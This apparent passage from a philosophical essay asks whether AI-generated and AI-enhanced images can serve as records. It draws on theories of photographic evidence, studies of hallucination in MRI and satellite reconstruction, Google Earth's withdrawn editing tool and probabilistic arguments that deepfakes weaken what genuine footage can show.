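Cohen and Meskin improve the objection in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004). A confused viewer can stop believing that the carnation is nearby and still see it, so seeing can't depend on that belief. They ask instead whether the process that produces the visual experience carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer. A mirror does, because moving the carnation would change the image, however confused the viewer is. A photograph does not, because someone can carry a photograph of their grandmother around the world without the image changing. A live video feed doesn't either, because moving the monitor twenty feet on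 a longer cable would leave the picture the same.

Cohen and Meskin's version explains why mirrors and photographs seem so different, and it does not depend on what any viewer believes. Vivian Mizrahi still defends transparency in *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), arguing that photographs share all the essential properties of transparent materials. Walton complained that his critics were merely legislating about the word "see", and Cohen and Meskin agree that the word is not worth fighting over. The choice of word matters little for knowledge, because both sides accept that photographs have an evidential value that paintings generally lack.

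### Photographs as a source of knowledge

Cohen and Meskin explain that value with an idea of information that they take from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A thermometer carries information about a room because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F if the thermometer reads 72°F than if it reads anything else, and because the reading would change if the temperature did. The same holds for a photograph of the woman with the red umbrella:

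$$P(\text{red umbrella} \mid \text{red patch}) \gg P(\text{red umbrella} \mid \text{no red patch})$$

The two probabilities are equal for a generated image of her crossing the street, unless the person who typed the prompt knew the colour and chose to report it.

Cohen and Meskin call photographs "spatially agnostic informants". On their account, photographs are especially useful because they can carry information about how things look without carrying information about where those things are. A mirror shows a carnation only to someone standing in the right place, but a photograph of it can be viewed anywhere.

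Carrying information does not fully explain why people treat photographs as evidence, because an accurate portrait also carries information about the sitter's looks. Cohen and Meskin add that viewers sort pictures into types. Viewers recognise a snapshot as a photograph and believe that photographs generally carry such information, but they recognise the portrait only as a painting, which they know may or may not be accurate. In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a later reply to a critic, Cohen and Meskin argue that people treat a picture as evidence only if they can recognise it as belonging to a type they believe to be informative. A photorealistic generated image misleads viewers because they sort it with photographs, although it lacks the information that photographs carry.

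Hopkins offers a different explanation, arguing that photography, when every part of it works properly, gives people a factive experience of what is in the picture. A mental state is factive if it cannot be wrong. For example, if someone thinks they see that a bus is full and it turns out to be half empty, they did not see that it was full. Photographs can still mislead, as when overexposure makes snow look greenish or a retoucher airbrushes an official off a balcony. Hopkins says that in every such case something went wrong that people can describe without mentioning accuracy, such as too much light on the film or a retoucher's interference. For a drawing, the only rule that would guarantee accuracy is to draw things as they were, which makes the guarantee trivial.

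Hopkins has to stretch his theory to cover a photograph of a royal's lookalike, where the camera has worked perfectly. He says the viewer has seen the wrong person in the picture. This saves the theory, but the viewer still cannot tell that anything is wrong.

Hopkins's remarks on digital cameras apply more directly to generators. Many cameras record only one of three colours at each point on the sensor, and software works out the other two from neighbouring points. Hopkins calls this an educated guess based on what is statistically likely. The guess can be wrong even when everything works as it should, so he concludes that experience of colour in such photographs is not factive. He adds that the problem is limited, because cameras estimate only some features. An image generator estimates all of them without any readings from the scene, so it can show a crash that never happened even when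 it is working properly.

The third account is based on the difference between perceptual knowledge and testimony. In *Photographically Based Knowledge* (2013), Dan Cavedon-Taylor argues that photographs give perceptual knowledge, whereas handmade pictures give only testimonial knowledge, passed on from the maker. A photograph can teach the viewer something the photographer never knew. Cavedon-Taylor also holds that viewers believe what they see in a photograph unless they have reason to doubt it.

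Magnus thinks it important to separate whether it is sensible to believe a picture by default from whether its content depends on what its maker believed, and criticises the philosopher Regina Rini for running the two together in her work on deepfakes. If official blueprints were nearly always right, it would be sensible to believe them by default, even though every line would depend on what a drafter believed. Someone may have to take a friend's word that a picture is an unedited photograph, but that does not make the photograph itself testimony. A viewer who accepts that it is a photograph can still find things in it that the friend never mentioned.

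All three accounts deal with what viewers can know, whereas the French critic Roland Barthes was more interested in the experience of looking. In *Camera Lucida* (1980) he wrote that "every photograph is a certificate of presence". He called the essence of photography "that-has-been", meaning that the thing in the picture must once have stood before the lens. Barthes knew that culture shapes how people read photographs, but he thought this did not weaken the photograph's connection to the past object.

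Anscomb (2019), in *On the Significance of Automaticity in Image-Making Practices*, rejects Walton's claim that people see the subjects of photographs and describes photographs as "perceptual evidence" instead. She attributes viewers' sense that the subject is present mostly to alief, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. If she is right, a generated portrait of someone who never existed could well produce the same sense of presence, even in a viewer who knows it was generated.

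### Lincoln in a funny hat

Magnus found that it is harder than it seems to argue from these theories that generated images can't show anything real. He typed the prompt "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate" into a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and kept the first result. The hat was little more than a pom-pom or a glow at the back of the head, but the man was recognisably Lincoln.

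Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln apparently did not shape the generated face, because he only supplied a name. Magnus thinks the face would have been different if Lincoln had looked different. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs of him would show it, and the generator learned his appearance partly from those photographs. The link is indirect, but that does not matter. In the 1890s McClure's Magazine printed a half-tone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early photograph on a metal plate), and if people can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, they can presumably see him in the reproduction. So the generated Lincoln passes the dependence test, like a photograph and unlike a painting.

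Magnus does not believe that people see Lincoln in the generated image the way they do in a photograph, and he considers four ways to avoid concluding that they do.

Magnus points out that many photographs depict things, so a picture can be both a depiction and mechanical. This responds to the objection that the image merely depicts Lincoln, as the head on a penny does.

Another objection is that people steer the process. Users often generate several pictures, choose one and try again, so their beliefs influence the result. But Magnus used the first picture he generated. The engineers who built the generator had beliefs about data and algorithms that affected the picture, but their beliefs about Lincoln affected it no more than his did.

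A critic could also deny that the picture depends on Lincoln's face at all. Magnus finds this implausible because of the nose example. He admits that the training pictures probably include paintings of Lincoln, which would introduce a small human element, but the puzzle would remain for a generator trained only on photographs.

Magnus accepts the reply that a generator can go wrong in ways a camera cannot, because it depends on words, both those attached to its training pictures and those in the user's prompt. When he changed the name in his prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", which sounds the same, he got a man who did not look much like Lincoln. He had tried the same thing on Midjourney in an earlier blog post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022). "Karl Marx" reliably produced pictures that looked like Marx, while "Karl Marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob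 and a scruffy man in glasses. Generators also drew fruit when users asked for an orange colour scheme. Like confusing "house" with "hearse", these mistakes come from words, so generated images fail the confusion test. Magnus concludes that they are less transparent than photographs, without deciding whether photographs are fully transparent.

This reply has a gap. Walton's test was about the mistakes of people who read a description or look at a picture, but the mistake over "Lynkon" happened inside the generator. Magnus can probably close the gap by following the error through to its effect on viewers. If someone posts the picture of the scruffy man as a portrait of Marx, other people may believe that Marx looked like that. Their mistake would then come from a similarity in spelling, which would not happen with a photograph.

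### After the spelling improves

Magnus tested generators that matched words to pictures fairly crudely. In a system like Lens, a language model rewrites the prompt before the generator uses it. That model would very probably recognise "Ehbruham Lynkon" as the president, which would make Magnus's most striking evidence out of date.

His reply would still hold if generators spelled perfectly. The confusion test is about the kind of mistake that happens when something goes wrong, however rarely, and a generator that spells perfectly still has to find its subject by name. Asked for John Adams, it may draw the second president of the United States when the user meant the living composer, though the two men look nothing alike. Wrong captions in the training data cause similar mistakes. A wrong name printed under a newspaper photograph doesn't change the face in it, but if many training pictures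 of one man carry another man's name, the generator will draw the wrong face.

The reply is weaker when the prompt contains no name. Users can now supply pictures as well as words, which Eldagsen calls standard practice in *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta's Algorithmic Photography*, an article he published with Astray in April 2026. If someone uploads a photograph of Lincoln and asks the generator to add a hat, the face comes from the photograph, and there is no name to misread. Or suppose engineers trained a generator only on photographs of Lincoln, without captions, and gave it a single button that produced a new portrait of him with each press. Magnus's objection would not apply because no words would be involved, yet it would still be odd to say that people see Lincoln in these portraits as they do in a photograph.

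So there must be a more basic reason, and it lies in the reply about dependence, which Magnus dismissed. He is right that the generated picture would have been different if Lincoln had had no nose. But he also concedes that nobody could match the pixels to points on Lincoln's face at a particular time, and this concession matters more than he allows. Suppose Lincoln had cut his cheek shaving on the morning of one sitting. The photograph from that sitting would show the cut, because it depends on how he looked at that moment. The generated portrait would look almost exactly the same with or without the cut, because it depends only on what many pictures of him have in common.

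This is also why a search for unnoticed detail, like the eBay buyer's, is pointless with a generated image. If a viewer finds an unfamiliar mole in a photograph of Lincoln, Lincoln probably had a mole. A mole in a generated image of him may come from photographs of him, from other people's faces or from the starting noise.

### Kinds, famous faces and single events

A generated image can teach people how things generally look if the generator learned from enough good photographs of them. Bird guides already use pictures in this way. Cohen and Meskin accept that even hand-drawn bird illustrations can be evidence in bird-watching, because readers recognise them as a type of picture that gets birds right. Eighteenth-century atlas makers also drew typical specimens that might not match any actual one.

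Experts check the pictures in a field guide or scientific atlas, but they usually haven't checked a generated image. An ornithologist could check a generated picture of a warbler and put it in a guide, where it would serve as well as a drawing. Readers would then be relying on the ornithologist. Without that check, they can't be sure the species exists. The Spanish artist Joan Fontcuberta has described how an algorithm can move through the space between categories and produce convincing flowers that don't exist in nature. A botanist might spot them, but people using the pictures to learn botany, who have the most to gain from pictures of flowers, could not.

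Famous people and places are like kinds in this respect, since generators learn them from large numbers of pictures. Magnus's portrait could teach someone that Lincoln had a beard. But the same method cannot supply what the pictures left out. In the 1890s, McClure's published Ida Tarbell's biography of Lincoln, which included a previously unpublished daguerreotype of him as a young man. A generator trained on every Lincoln portrait already in print might have made a picture of him at that age, perhaps even a good likeness, but nobody could have known it was good without something like the daguerreotype.

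Generated images are worst at showing single events, since nothing about the woman's crossing influenced the generated picture of her. A widely reproduced news photograph is a partial exception, because a generator trained on many copies of it may produce something close to it. That image would preserve some details of the event, but a viewer would need the original photograph to tell which ones, and could then use the original instead.

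### A certificate of plausibility

A generated image may certify that something is plausible, even if it cannot certify that it happened. Gallo (2026), in *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, proposes that Barthes's "that-has-been" gives way to "that-could-be". One of Gallo's examples is the generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in 2023. Gallo argues that viewers of such pictures mainly ask whether the picture fits what they already know, the shared knowledge that the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco called the encyclopaedia, rather than whether the thing in it existed. Generators are good at making pictures that pass this test because they learn what familiar things look like.

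Gallo also revises Barthes's three roles in photography: the photographer, the person or thing in front of the camera, and the viewer. With a generated image, the prompt writer and the generator share the photographer's role, and the training data replaces the thing in front of the camera. The viewer belongs to an audience that approves the picture by liking and sharing it, and the maker can keep adjusting the picture until the audience accepts it.

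This is a persuasive account of how people come to be fooled, but the word "certificate" is less helpful. Light from the object backed Barthes's certificate, whereas Gallo says explicitly that plausibility comes from how people interpret a picture and guarantees nothing about what it shows. People who saw the Pentagon picture already knew that buildings can explode. The picture fitted that knowledge without adding to it, and would have fitted it equally well on any other day. Gallo warns that online audiences treat plausibility as proof, especially when many others have already shared the picture.

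### Fontcuberta against Eldagsen and Astray

Gallo draws on Fontcuberta, who has spent five decades making art about photography's claim to truth. In his book *Immagini Latenti*, published in Italy in March 2026, Fontcuberta proposes calling photorealistic generated images "algorithmic photography". He also discusses *The Electrician* and the flamingo photograph. In reply, Eldagsen and Astray translated extracts from the book with several AI tools and printed them alongside their objections.

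Fontcuberta argues that generated pictures could reasonably count as second-generation photographs, because generators learn from billions of photographs and their pictures carry "photographic DNA". He accepts that camera pictures and generated pictures come from different processes, and even calls the generated ones "images without a real referent". But when digital cameras arrived, people kept the noun "photography" and added "digital" or "analogue" without confusion. He compares photography to a lemon tree in his garden that began to bear oranges after twenty-five years, probably because of an old graft.

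Eldagsen and Astray answer that digital cameras still capture light. Eldagsen says a generator inherits the style of photographs but lacks what defines photography, the direct physical relation between light, a real event and a sensor. He prefers the term "promptography", which also covers sounds and texts made from prompts. Astray remarks that, by Fontcuberta's reasoning, a ten-dollar Van Gogh print from a gift shop would be a second-generation painting.

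The gift-shop print is an awkward example for Astray's side because, although it is not a painting, it depends on the canvas almost point for point, so a buyer can learn from it where Van Gogh put the yellow. A copy can carry information about an original without belonging to the same medium, so the name we give an image does little to settle whether it can show anything real. Fontcuberta's "DNA" makes the same point as Magnus's example of Lincoln's nose and has the same limit, since the generator keeps what many photographs have in common and loses most of what each one recorded. There is still a practical reason to agree with Eldagsen that generated images should not be called photography. If people judge a picture by the type they take it to be, as Cohen and Meskin argue, then using the same word for both types encourages them to trust generated images as they would photographs.

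Fontcuberta makes a better argument about evidence, saying that a picture's truth and documentary status depend on its use and context rather than on how it was made. In *Coming Out of the Dark* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024), he wrote that people had been making the evidential value of photography "an act of faith", and that AI is now removing the blindfold. Much of the history of photography supports him. Mumler made his spirit photographs with a real camera, and press photographers earned trust partly by punishing fakers. Eldagsen calls the claim that every image has always been a fiction "only half true", because even a carefully framed and edited photograph begins with light from a real event. Astray accepts that photographers choose what to leave out, and says that this is why documentary pictures need captions.

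An image needs context to serve as evidence, but context cannot supply information that the process of making the image left out. Suppose a court receives a photograph of a car crash. The photograph proves very little until someone testifies where and when they took it. After that, a juror can look at it and notice a skid mark that no witness mentioned. If the picture is generated, the witness can swear to every word of the prompt, and the skid mark will still be no evidence of one on the road. Relying on a photograph also does not require the blind faith that Fontcuberta describes. Hopkins grants that viewers gamble on the equipment having worked and nobody having interfered, but people make similar gambles whenever they learn anything, and a gamble can be reasonable.

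Fontcuberta wrote in 2024 that it was still technically possible to tell whether a picture came from a camera or a computer. He proposed, half in jest, training "blade runners" to unmask generated images, after the film in which special agents hunt robots that pass for human. But in *Joan Fontcuberta. Photography That (Reveals) Rebels*, his announcement of a seminar for October 2026, he still describes photography as a means of simulating, shaping and inventing the world as well as capturing it.

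The artist Grégory Chatonsky went further in a reply published with a reprint of Eldagsen and Astray's article. He argues that the image "has never been proof" and that the line between photographs and generated images was only ever an institutional fiction. He is right if proof means certainty, which eyesight doesn't provide either, but wrong if it means evidence, as the eBay buyers show. In the same text, he describes photography as an optical capture that depends on something real being physically present, which is the difference Eldagsen was defending.

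Chatonsky thinks that who controls the generators matters more than what people call the images. A few companies choose the training pictures and the rules about what a generator may draw, mostly out of public view. Their control affects knowledge as well as politics. Generated images are most informative about how things generally look, and a company that changes the training pictures can change what a typical street, nurse or flower looks like to everyone who uses its generator.

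## Is a picture still a record when AI has sharpened it or filled it in?

A generated image is not a record of any particular street. Enhanced images are harder to judge because they begin with a real recording. In a sharpened photo of a parked white van, the number plate is real, but the clear characters that the model put in place of the blur may not match it.

### One reading, many scenes

The difficulty already appears with two points of light. Suppose a camera is too coarse to separate two neighbouring points and records only their average brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). It records 50. Both points might be mid-grey, at 50 and 50. They might also be 100 and 0, or 0 and 100, or 70 and 30. If *m* is their average and *d* is half the difference between them, the two points are

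$$a = m + d, \qquad b = m - d$$

The camera measured *m* but recorded nothing about *d*, which could be anything from −50 to 50. A program that sharpens the picture has to fill in a value for *d* from its training.

Suppose the training pictures contained 1,000 pairs of points that averaged 50. In 900 pairs the left point was white (100) and the right one black (0), and in the other 100 pairs the order was reversed. A program that returns the most common answer gives 100 and 0, a sharp edge. If the new scene is like the training pictures, that edge is right nine times in ten and reversed the tenth time. A program trained to keep its squared error low gives the weighted average, 90 and 10, which matches none of the 1,000 pairs. Blurring either answer again gives 50, which matches the camera's reading, so this check cannot detect any wrong answer with the same average.

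Real pictures have the same problem on a larger scale. Software that enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction produces sixteen values for every one recorded, so it has to infer fifteen of them from other information. Neighbouring readings and knowledge of how scenes usually look narrow the possible values, often by a lot, but how much varies from one detail to the next, even within one picture.

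### A 4 that came back as a 9

Mathematicians call the task of working back from an incomplete measurement to a scene an inverse problem, and engineers call realistic-looking but false detail in the answer a hallucination. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, show that some hallucination is unavoidable, however good the program. They consider all the realistic scenes that could have produced a given measurement and take the two that differ most. If the distance between those two is *D*, any single answer must be at least half of *D* away from one of them:

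$$\text{worst error} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

In the example of the two points, an answer of 50 and 50 is wrong by 50 at each point whichever edge was really there, while an answer of 100 and 0 is either exactly right or wrong by 100 at each point. Sharper pictures therefore have a larger possible error. According to the theory, though, a program whose answers are realistic and fit the measurement can't insert false details above a certain size, which researchers can estimate from the physics of the instrument and a collection of example pictures.

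The group tested this on handwritten digits. They shrank pictures of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained a network to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. They trained one version on clean small pictures and two on small pictures with added noise. The first restored 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the kinds it had never seen, because no two digits in the collection shrank to the same small picture. Noise made some small pictures indistinguishable, and false digits became more common as the noise grew. The version with the most noise turned a 4 into a clear 9. When that 9 was shrunk, it matched the small picture of the 4 to within the noise, so the small picture could not show which digit was correct. Leaving 4s out of the training set made a mistake in that direction more likely.

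Iagaru and colleagues also describe a way to test whether the data support a particular detail. The user picks a detail to add or remove, and the method filters out any part of the change that the instrument would have registered. If the altered picture still looks realistic, the data fit both versions. They tried it on pictures from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which software sharpens from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. In one place, buildings in good repair and buildings in poor repair both fitted the original data, so no program could determine from that picture which was right. In another, removing a group of houses left a blur instead of open ground, because the satellite had registered the houses. Any program whose output fits the data will draw something like them.

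The method works only if engineers know how the instrument turns a scene into data and that process is linear, as blurring is. Someone also has to think of the alternative detail and judge by eye whether it looks realistic. But with this method, a user can answer a specific question about a single house instead of a vague one about whether to trust the software.

### Lesions that come and go

The question matters most at present in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner collects raw signal samples over several minutes, and software computes the picture from them. Collecting fewer samples shortens the scan, which is easier on the patient and reduces blur from movement, but it leaves gaps that a trained model fills. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reports that commercial products typically make scans two to four times as fast,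 and that manufacturers publish little about how these products work.

Iagaru and colleagues simulated an eightfold speed-up on brain scans. They pasted in a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in a small gland deep in the brain, after removing the part of it that the faster scan would have picked up. The altered picture still looked like a natural scan with a cyst, but the reconstruction showed no cyst, so a patient with that cyst could have received a clean-looking scan. By contrast, a mass from another patient left a clear trace in the raw samples, so software that fits the data could not have invented it. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of each kind of error from earlier work. In one, the software added a fold to a brain, and in the other, it removed the evidence of torn cartilage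 in a knee.

Developers could easily miss such errors because of how they score their software. The usual score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the reconstruction with a full scan and averages the squared error over every point. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 5-millimetre cube. On their assumptions, the score falls by about 0.03 decibels, which means that the average squared error rises by around 0.7 per cent. They also reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and an assessment by human readers on the same scans. The true number may be higher, because they classified the studies mostly from titles and abstracts. They linked 39 per cent of the studies of generative methods to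 hallucination, but only about one in nine studies of these methods used human readers. They also linked 47 per cent of the studies of self-supervised methods, which usually train without complete scans to copy, to hallucination, and none of those studies used readers.

It is less clear how often this happens to patients. Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with faster ones made with Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product. Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. The faster scans contained new artefacts in 84.8 per cent of sequences (a sequence is one type of MRI picture), yet overall quality was as good or better in 95.7 per cent. Some artefacts looked like disease in the temporal lobes, which the researchers ruled out by checking other pictures from the same examination. But an artefact can be any feature that doesn't correspond to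 anatomy, so 84.8 per cent is not the rate of invented lesions. The study does show that a scan can look as good or better and still contain more false features.

Haller and colleagues think that invented and vanishing lesions are probably rare at the scan speeds recommended for clinics, but they say the problem has been poorly investigated. Only 27 of the 93 studies of commercial products they collected clearly examined small lesions. In one of these, which covered 33 patients, the faster scans missed five of 94 brain metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere), mostly small and faint ones. That study used unusual scan settings, so other clinics might do better.

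Some results are reassuring. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers judged 120 cases. They rated the pictures from scans run at three times the normal speed better than the full scans. At six times the normal speed, detection of significant cancers fell, but not by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.08, meaning that a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the speed made no difference). *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI reconstruction in 47 patients and found that the one that also sharpens the picture helped readers find metastases.

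These studies give fair support for moderate acceleration, at least for the lesions that readers were looking for. They provide much less evidence about small, faint lesions, where losses are expected from both the theory and the metastasis study. They also measure how well readers interpret the scans rather than how patients fare. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, a systematic review, found no prospective study of reconstruction from raw data that had shown an effect on patient outcomes.

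Manufacturers build in a safeguard. Zeller, who works for Siemens, writes in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that Deep Resolve Boost has to stay consistent with the scanner's raw data. That prevents the software from inventing things wildly, but as the two points of light showed, an answer can fit the data and still be wrong. Zeller also warns that the software tends to smooth regions that would otherwise look noisy, which can mislead radiologists trained on older pictures. They learned to read noise as a sign that the scanner had little information about a region.

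### The defence that every picture is processed

Engineers reasonably reply that every picture is processed before anyone sees it. Digital cameras estimate much of the colour in every photograph, as Hopkins pointed out, and an MRI scan is entirely computed. Haller and colleagues recall that compressed sensing, an earlier method of computing scans from fewer samples, also raised fears of false features and is now routine. Even the label "photograph" gives readers little information about processing. Hausken, in *Photography,*, or the missing asterisk*, points to a 2023 caption in The Guardian that described a picture as the work of an AI image generator and then credited it as "Photograph: Amnesty International".

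Processing alone doesn't disqualify a picture as a record. Mechanical objectivity, the nineteenth-century ideal of the untouched image, would disqualify almost every medical scan. But processing methods differ in whether people can check the added detail and know how large its error is.

A camera's colour estimates do well by this standard. Anyone can photograph a card of known colours and measure how large the errors are and where they occur, usually along fine edges. Hospitals can run a similar test by scanning a phantom, an object of known structure. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in such tests, AI reconstruction of X-ray scans preserved or improved the visibility of faint lesions when the radiation dose was moderately reduced. At much lower doses, small faint lesions could become harder to see even when the noise measurements were good. Each test therefore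 measures the error for only one program, one dose and one kind of lesion, and a hospital that changes any of them needs a new test.

Running the program again takes less work, but it catches only some errors. With a diffusion model, a detail that appears in one run and vanishes in the next probably came from the starting noise. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* separates such arbitrary errors from systematic ones, which recur every time. The network trained without any 4s, for example, would probably have drawn a 9 on every run. Giving the same data to separate teams who don't see one another's results is a stronger test, because it exposes details that depend on one team's choices. Agreement between the teams is still weaker evidence than the agreement between different kinds of microscope that impressed Hacking, because the teams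 start from the same measurement, and their programs may fill its gaps in the same way if they were trained on the same examples.

Suppose a phone's software has been trained on thousands of good photographs of the Moon, and the phone's owner photographs the Moon through haze. The software adds craters that the lens could not resolve. Because the Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, the craters may all be in the right places, and the owner can check them against an atlas. But if a meteorite had made a new crater the night before, the picture would probably not have shown it, just as the generated portrait of Lincoln would not have shown the shaving cut. The added craters can be accurate without being a record of that night. The owner could test whether the software adds craters by photographing a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon on a computer screen, since any sharp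 crater in the result must have come from the software.

The sharpened image of the van's number plate is less reliable, because no atlas shows what was at the kerb. Suppose that 200 registered plates would have left the same smudge, and the model prints one of them in sharp characters. If nothing else favours that plate, it has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, but the characters look as clear as they would if it were certain. A list of all 200 plates would be far more useful to the police, who could check which ones belong to white vans. They could start with the plate in the picture as a lead, provided that they checked it and were ready to drop it.

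If a lawyer shows jurors a sharpened video of a shooting, and a dark patch in someone's hand has become a gun, the jurors can't go and look at the hand. They can watch the original video, which contains everything the camera recorded, and an expert can make it larger or brighter without inventing anything. The sharpened version would help them only if the added detail were correct, but whether the person held a gun is what they are trying to decide.

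Enhanced pictures of faces are dangerous for the same reason. Many faces could match a blurred picture, but the model returns only one, perhaps with features common in its training pictures. When someone posts the result online as a picture of a wanted person, viewers compare their neighbours with a face partly based on pictures of strangers. Unlike number plates, faces aren't listed in a register, so nobody can count how many others would match.

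### Fires on a real island

In all these cases the software was meant to recover what was there. On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool that let users alter the pictures in Google Earth, its map built from satellite and aerial imagery. In the launch announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) invited users to zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see. The suggestions included Pompeii before the eruption and a lakeside cabin on an empty plot. The model worked from Google's real imagery of the place, so an imaginary addition could appear in accurate surroundings.

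Users soon asked for other things. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes how NPR, the American public radio network, easily made pictures of fires on Iran's Kharg Island, the site of a major oil terminal, and of a flooded US Capitol. The researcher Henk van Ess asked for a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other scenes, and the tool blocked none of his requests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), an analyst at the organization placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

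Google withdrew the tool the next day and said it would work on stronger safeguards. In its defence, the company pointed out that the generated pictures carried a watermark and never appeared in the main Google Earth view, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). That differs from altering the map itself, but people were sharing screenshots, which circulate without the map.

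The tool mattered because investigators use Google Earth to work out where someone filmed a video from a war zone, by matching its roads and roofs against the satellite view. Van Ess objected that Google was letting people make fakes "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". This method is also weak against such fakes. The coastline and storage tanks in the Kharg Island picture should match a real satellite image because they came from one, so the match confirms the place but isn't evidence of the fire.

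Earlier, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, fake pictures of a damaged American base in Bahrain appeared in Iranian media. Brumfiel reports that someone had apparently made them from Google Earth images with Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base had been damaged, though not in the way the fakes depicted. Anyone who believed the fakes would have been right that the base was hit, but only by luck, and wrong about which buildings were damaged. The satellite images could settle the matter because their content depended on the state of the base when they were taken.

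### Figures without an experiment

Scientific papers also rely on pictures, such as microscope images of cells, and readers usually assume that each one shows a real specimen. The opinion article *AI images are more convincing than ever* (Li, 2026) warns that anyone can now fake a scientific image and that fakes are getting into journals. Nobody knows how many, because only detected fakes can be counted.

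An experiment on X-rays gives some idea of how well experts would spot AI-generated images. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real and half generated. Before the researchers explained the purpose of the study, 41 per cent of the radiologists noticed that some of the pictures made with ChatGPT's image generator were artificial. Once they knew that fakes were present, they sorted that set correctly 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A scientist reviewing a paper for a journal is more like the radiologists before the explanation, with no particular reason to suspect a figure. Reviewers may also do worse than radiologists, who look at X-rays all day, if a paper's images come from a technique they seldom use.

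The defence of processing depends on comparing the processed image with the original measurement, and a fabricated figure has no measurement behind it. An honest author who sharpened a microscope image with AI can send the journal the original file, and a reviewer can see which features were already in it. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar check for hospitals, tying each scan to the machine that made it and to the hospital's image logs. A journal that asks for original files will catch careless fabricators, but a determined one could generate those files too. Other laboratories can still repeat the experiment, though that takes far longer than making the figure did.

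## Do convincing fakes reduce what genuine pictures can teach?

A fabricated figure misleads the readers who believe it. It may also harm readers of honest papers, because anyone who knows that some published pictures were not made from a real specimen has less reason to rely on the rest. The content of a genuine picture still depends on the cells under the microscope, but a reader who cannot tell it from a fake has to allow for the possibility that it is one.

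### Counting the false positives

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that convincing fakes reduce what people can learn from genuine videos. He compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, some of which have red, yellow and black bands much like those of venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, a hiker who can't tell the two apart learns less from seeing the bands, even though coral snakes are as venomous as before. People have trusted video partly because faking it took so much time and money. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports Fallis's view that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make.

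Fallis makes "less information" precise with an account by Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals come to mean things. On this account, a picture carries the information that an event happened if such a picture is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. The larger the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the picture carries. Cohen and Meskin's comparison of photographs with thermometers relies on a similar idea. A high rate of false positives, meaning pictures of events that did not happen, therefore lowers a picture's value.

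Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose a newspaper hears 1,000 rumours about politicians taking bribes, and 100 of them are true. Somebody filmed the bribe in half of the true cases, so 50 true rumours come with footage. If fakers have made convincing footage for 1 per cent of the 900 false rumours, 9 false rumours come with footage too. The paper then has 59 clips, 50 of them genuine, and a clip raises the chance that its rumour is true from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. If the fakers have covered 20 per cent of the false rumours, there are 180 fakes beside the same 50 genuine clips, and the chance is only about 22 per cent. With *E* for the event and *F* for footage of it, the second calculation is

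$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.22$$

Skyrms measures the gain in bits, so that each doubling of the probability counts as one bit:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E)}$$

Certainty would be worth about 3.3 bits here, since going from 10 to 100 per cent takes a little over three doublings.

| False rumours that come with footage | Fake clips beside the 50 genuine ones | Chance that a rumour with footage is true | Gain in bits |
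|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 85% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 45 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 180 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 450 | 10% | 0 |

If half of true rumours have real footage and half of false ones have fakes, a newspaper learns nothing from a clip. If fakes are more common than that, a clip counts against the rumour. This can happen at much lower rates of fakery when genuine footage is rare, as it is for bribes paid in private offices. Suppose a rumour has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If real footage exists for 1 per cent of true rumours and fakes exist for 2 per cent of false ones, a clip lowers that chance to about 5 per cent.

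The loss also depends on how well the viewer can spot fakes. An investigator who rejected nine fakes in ten, and never a genuine clip, would cut the 20 per cent rate to 2 per cent and bring the chance back up to about 74 per cent. A second clip of the same bribe would raise the chance from 22 per cent to about 41 per cent, but only if it came from a source unconnected to the first. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris concedes in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that one person with a generator could mass-produce videos that agree with each other.

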